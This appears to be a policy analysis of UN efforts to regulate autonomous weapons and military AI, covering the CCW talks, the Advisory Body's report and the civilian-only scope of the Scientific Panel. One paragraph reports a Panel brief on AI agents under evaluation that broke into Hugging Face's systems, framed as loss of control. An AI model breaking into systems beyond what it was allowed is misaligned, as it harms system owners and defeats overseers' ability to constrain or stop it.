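Supporters of a binding instrument appear to have enough votes to pursue one through the General Assembly. Near the middle of the Review Conference, 98 states supported such an instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 100, with the United States, Russia and Israel opposed to binding measures. Abstentions do not count in Assembly votes, so 98 votes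 would be enough for a two-thirds majority unless 50 or more states voted against. The sponsors have had enough votes to try the Assembly route, but have preferred to write resolutions that support the CCW.

They are cautious because the countries that would stay out of a treaty hold much of the relevant military power. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots itself says that the American and Russian weapons programmes show countries competing for an advantage through autonomy. China, India, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye did not vote for the 2025 paragraph on future negotiations. Even the 42 states that said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate wanted to do so "within the CCW", according to their statement on the Automated Decision Research page.

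Campaigners answer that consensus gives those same powers control over everyone else's rules. Stop Killer Robots wants a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". States negotiating on their own could include the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, which has little chance in the CCW. They could also agree not to buy or transfer prohibited weapons, which would shrink the market for manufacturers in countries that stayed out.

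Both sides can cite the three precedents. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties exist because their supporters stopped waiting for consensus, and most states have joined the landmine treaty. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either. The nuclear ban is an even weaker precedent. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, and it had 74 parties by October 2025, although 119 states voted for the Assembly's resolution supporting it that December. Governments vote for treaties more readily than they ratify them, so not all 98 supporters in Geneva should be expected to become parties.

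The landmine ban also shows that a treaty can lose members when security worsens. Several European states, including Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, decided in 2025 to leave the ban because they feared Russia. All three abstained that November on the paragraph noting the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Finland also left the mine ban but voted for that paragraph. Still, a government that wants to have landmines again is unlikely to give up a new weapon before it knows how useful the weapon will be.

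That makes autonomous weapons a harder case than landmines, which armies had used for decades and could replace. The best reason to leave the CCW anyway is that an agreement reached there may achieve very little. If Russia and the United States insist on a text that repeats existing law, a treaty among a hundred states would at least create new duties for those states and a standard by which to criticise the rest. Even modest binding limits from the CCW would probably protect more people, if the main powers accepted them, than strict rules that those powers ignored. But Russia refused even the word "negotiate" on the last night of the Review Conference, which gave little reason to expect such limits.

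Treaty supporters now have to decide how long to wait. Three days after the conference, Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave his personal assessment in Deen's article for Inter Press Service. He thinks the most committed states are increasingly prepared to act outside the CCW if it remains blocked. He also thinks a new Oslo Process depends on whether the expert group achieves anything in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the majority then has the will to act. He did not say that such a process was already under way.

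## Military uses in Governing AI for Humanity and the civilian bodies that followed

### What the Advisory Body wrote about weapons

In October 2023, António Guterres and the Red Cross appealed for a treaty on autonomous weapons. That month Guterres also set up the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI to advise him on AI in general. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), is about 100 pages long and deals with weapons mainly in Box 3, which is one page long.

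The box begins with the risks of military AI, including arms races, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of weapons to armed groups. The Advisory Body then argues on legal and moral grounds that "kill decisions should not be automated through AI". It calls for red lines around unlawful uses, including "relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously".

Read literally, that red line is stricter than the two-tier treaty Guterres had proposed. It would outlaw a ship's anti-missile gun if AI chose the targets, but it would not cover mines or other autonomous weapons that work without AI. In the same box, the Advisory Body noted that 120 states supported a treaty and urged governments to follow up on the call to complete one by 2026, but did not explain how its red line would fit into one. It also asked states not to use military AI in ways that break international law, which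 already binds them.

The practical proposals in the box are more modest:

- States should use contracts and other means to make weapons manufacturers conduct legal and technical reviews.
- They should agree on how to test and verify military AI, and share good practice.
- They should keep powerful systems away from criminal and terrorist groups, including when they decommission old ones.
- Independent advisory boards could scrutinise military applications throughout their life cycle.

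The proposal on manufacturers goes beyond Article 36, which requires states to conduct reviews. The Advisory Body wanted these reviews to prevent "unethical design and development". Two years later, states removed the references to ethics and to design and development from the Geneva expert group's text.

### Seven recommendations, none on weapons

The report's seven numbered recommendations are a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a capacity development network, a global fund, a data framework and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. None concerns weapons. The body's press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), lists all seven without mentioning weapons. Yet one member of the body, the international lawyer Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, called weaponised AI and autonomous weapons the biggest threat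 in an interview for Silicon Republic's *UN AI body*.

The Advisory Body stated its civilian focus in one sentence about the proposed AI office, in the executive summary: "The focus should be on civilian applications of AI." The main text describes the office at greater length but omits this sentence, and neither passage gives a reason for the civilian focus.

The Advisory Body's terms of reference, printed in an annex, do not exclude military AI, but they instruct members to "avoid duplication with existing forums and processes" and to respect current UN structures. This instruction is the most likely explanation for the civilian focus, because the Geneva expert group was already discussing autonomous weapons. Lack of interest seems less likely, since the body held three expert consultations on peace and security, more than on any other subject.

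The UN advisory body also knew that experts were worried about military AI. In May 2024 its supporting office polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries about harms that might become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. 75 per cent were concerned or very concerned about states' use of AI in armed conflict. Only damage to information integrity worried more of them, at 78 per cent. Average concern about armed conflict was 4.20 out of 5 among experts from outside the UN's Western group and 4.03 among those from within it. The organisers invited experts from their own networks, so the poll reflects the views of well-connected experts, not the whole field.

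The Advisory Body used these regional differences to criticise other AI initiatives. In a footnote, it named the use of AI in armed conflict as one of several topics that matter to under-represented regions but rarely reach the agenda. The same criticism applies to its own seven recommendations, none of which specifically addresses AI in armed conflict.

In another footnote, *Governing AI for Humanity* suggested that several UN agencies could contribute to the policy dialogue, including the Office for Disarmament Affairs "on regulating AI in military systems". That would have given military AI a regular place in a discussion otherwise devoted to civilian uses.

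The closing chapter on institutional models further weakens the case for a civilian focus. In it, the Advisory Body listed what an international AI agency might do, including monitoring AI systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of humanitarian law. It did not recommend creating such an agency, because it had found little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation. It also wrote that UN agencies can easily tell civilian applications from military ones in aviation and shipping, but that "this is not the case with general-purpose AI".

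### How the exclusion entered UN texts

The UN General Assembly had already separated civilian from military AI six months before the report appeared. In March 2024 it adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote. The resolution applies only to "artificial intelligence systems in the non-military domain". The United States drafted it, and more than 120 other states backed it, according to Mishra (2024) in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. Resolution 78/311, on international cooperation to build AI capacity, followed later in the year.

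On 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its report, world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad programme for reforming international cooperation, and its annex, the Global Digital Compact. In the Pact itself, they decided to continue assessing the risks of military AI. The UN General Assembly later took note of that decision in its *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*. In the Compact, the leaders agreed to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance, which correspond to the Advisory Body's first two recommendations.

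Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations on how the two bodies would work, which produced UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Between June and August 2025, the scope clause became stricter in the third revision and again in the fourth.

| Version | Wording | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Second revision, June | The Compact's "objectives, principles, commitments and actions to be undertaken in the non-military domain" | The Compact |
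| Third revision, June | "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes" | The resolution |
| Fourth revision, July, and final text, August | "limited to the non-military domain" | The resolution and all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue |

Under the third revision, Panel members could have argued that they were free to examine what their civilian findings meant for armies. The final wording makes that argument much harder. The clause is in the preamble, which guides how the resolution is interpreted but imposes no obligations. Panel members still have good reason to respect it, because the Assembly appoints them.

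Conversely, the UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, states that it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

### The Panel and the Dialogue in 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the Panel's main task is to write one annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report assessing existing research and present it to the Global Dialogue.

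The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven subject areas. None is military AI, though one combines security with systems and environmental effects. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The Panel's remit therefore includes some malicious uses of AI, although it excludes military uses.

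The UN had scheduled the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for the following week in Geneva. Bruun and colleagues write that its remit includes gaps in AI capacity, open-source models, transparency and human oversight of AI in compliance with international law. The Geneva expert group is also divided over human oversight, but the Dialogue may discuss it only for civilian systems. The scope clause does not bind Guterres. *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* (Hale, 2026) reports that in mid-July he called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and demanded a global ban.

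The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came closer to questions of security in September with its first thematic brief, which examined how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". In the Advisory Body's poll two years earlier, fewer than half the experts had been concerned about unintended actions by AI systems.

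The Panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably "direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". This definition covers a drone that ignores a recall order as well as a hacking agent. The Panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a term the UN normally uses for states' joint response to threats to peace. The findings it announced were about a company's agents, but any army that uses similar agents will face the same problem.

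### The case for keeping the subjects apart

Supporters of the civilian bodies can point to how easily governments agreed on them. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) presents the consensus on resolution 79/325 as evidence of broad international support. Russia and North Korea, which voted against the military AI resolution a few months later, did not force a vote on resolution 79/325. A Panel with a military remit would probably have faced the same opposition.

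Leaving out weapons helped to get the two bodies established, but it did not persuade the United States, which has the leading AI companies, to take part. The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025 but rejected the Dialogue in the Security Council a month later and stayed away from its launch. According to Bruun and colleagues, it argued that centralised control and global governance would stifle innovation and empower authoritarian uses of AI.

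Another argument concerns expertise. The Assembly chose Geneva for its 2026 exchanges on military AI, and Bruun and colleagues interpret this as a wish to use the knowledge built up there over a decade of talks on autonomous weapons. They add that diplomats in Geneva may be better able to keep the two military discussions from duplicating each other. A general forum would need years to learn as much about target profiles and weapons reviews.

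Governments also want to protect their defence programmes. In the First Committee in 2025, the American delegate warned against a global regime with control over American forces, and the expert group's draft made even voluntary exchanges on weapons reviews subject to national security. This concern is a strong reason not to give an international panel access to classified systems, but a weaker reason to stop the Panel from discussing military AI at all, because the Panel's task is to assess existing research, and much research on the reliability of AI is public.

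### The case against, and a system between the mandates

The main objection to the separation is that the same technology serves both civilian and military purposes. The Advisory Body itself wrote that many AI technologies are "not simply dual-use but inherently 're-purposable'". Viveros Álvarez told Silicon Republic that terrorists and organised criminals could easily turn civilian technology into weapons. The Panel can probably examine her example, since crime and terrorism are not obviously "military purposes", but it cannot examine an army that lawfully does the same on a much larger scale.

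Governments are meanwhile addressing military and civilian AI together in their own policies. Bruun and colleagues note that the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers civilian innovation and calls on the armed forces to "aggressively adopt AI". That October, the European Commission made defence one of 11 flagship sectors in its strategy for spreading the use of AI, although the EU had traditionally kept military and civilian AI separate.

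A hypothetical case shows where the UN's division between civilian and military AI causes trouble. An army buys a general-purpose AI model of the kind offices use and connects it to drone video and intercepted calls. The model ranks suspected enemy positions and recommends which to strike first. An officer has half a minute to approve each strike. The model mistakes an ambulance depot for a supply base and produces a convincing explanation, and the officer approves the strike.

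| Forum | Can it examine the army's use? | Can it examine the underlying model? |
|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group | No, because an officer orders each strike | No |
| General Assembly talks on military AI | Yes | Only as part of a military system |
| Scientific Panel | No | Yes, in civilian use |
| Global Dialogue | No | Yes, in civilian use |
| Security Council | Yes, if members see a threat to peace | Yes, on the same condition |
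| Secretary-General | Yes | Yes |

The system would become an autonomous weapon if the army let it launch strikes without approval. The expert group would then have a mandate to discuss it, even though the model and its errors would be the same.

The Assembly's work on military AI fits the case best. Its first resolution covers "systems that support military operations", and UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* names decision-support systems as an example. In the views that Guterres collected for a 2025 report, states listed the shrinking time for targeting decisions among the main challenges, according to Bruun and colleagues. Guterres had recommended a dedicated process to deal with military AI comprehensively. The three days of exchanges planned for June 2026 were at most a first step towards one, since they were to produce only a factual summary.

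The Panel could study why the model makes things up, how often it does so and whether people trust it too readily, but not what those faults mean for choosing targets. In the Dialogue, governments could discuss how developers test such models before release, but this army's purchase would be outside the remit. The Secretary-General could only comment on the case. The Security Council could consider all of it, though any of the five permanent members could veto a decision.

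Three UN forums cover AI targeting advice. One, which has almost no power, deals with the army's use of the model, and the other two deal with the model itself. The UN lacks a standing expert body that can trace an error from the company's training and testing to the strike. Humanitarian law binds the officer and the state throughout, but investigators who want to know why the model failed would need evidence about both its development and the army's use of it.

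Delegates in Geneva could narrow the gap without a new mandate, because the scope clause limits what the Panel does, not who uses its published work. The expert group could read the September brief alongside its own text on human control. Bringing the disarmament office into the Dialogue, as the Advisory Body's footnote proposed, would be harder. States would have to change the clause that helped them agree on the Dialogue before they could discuss military systems there.
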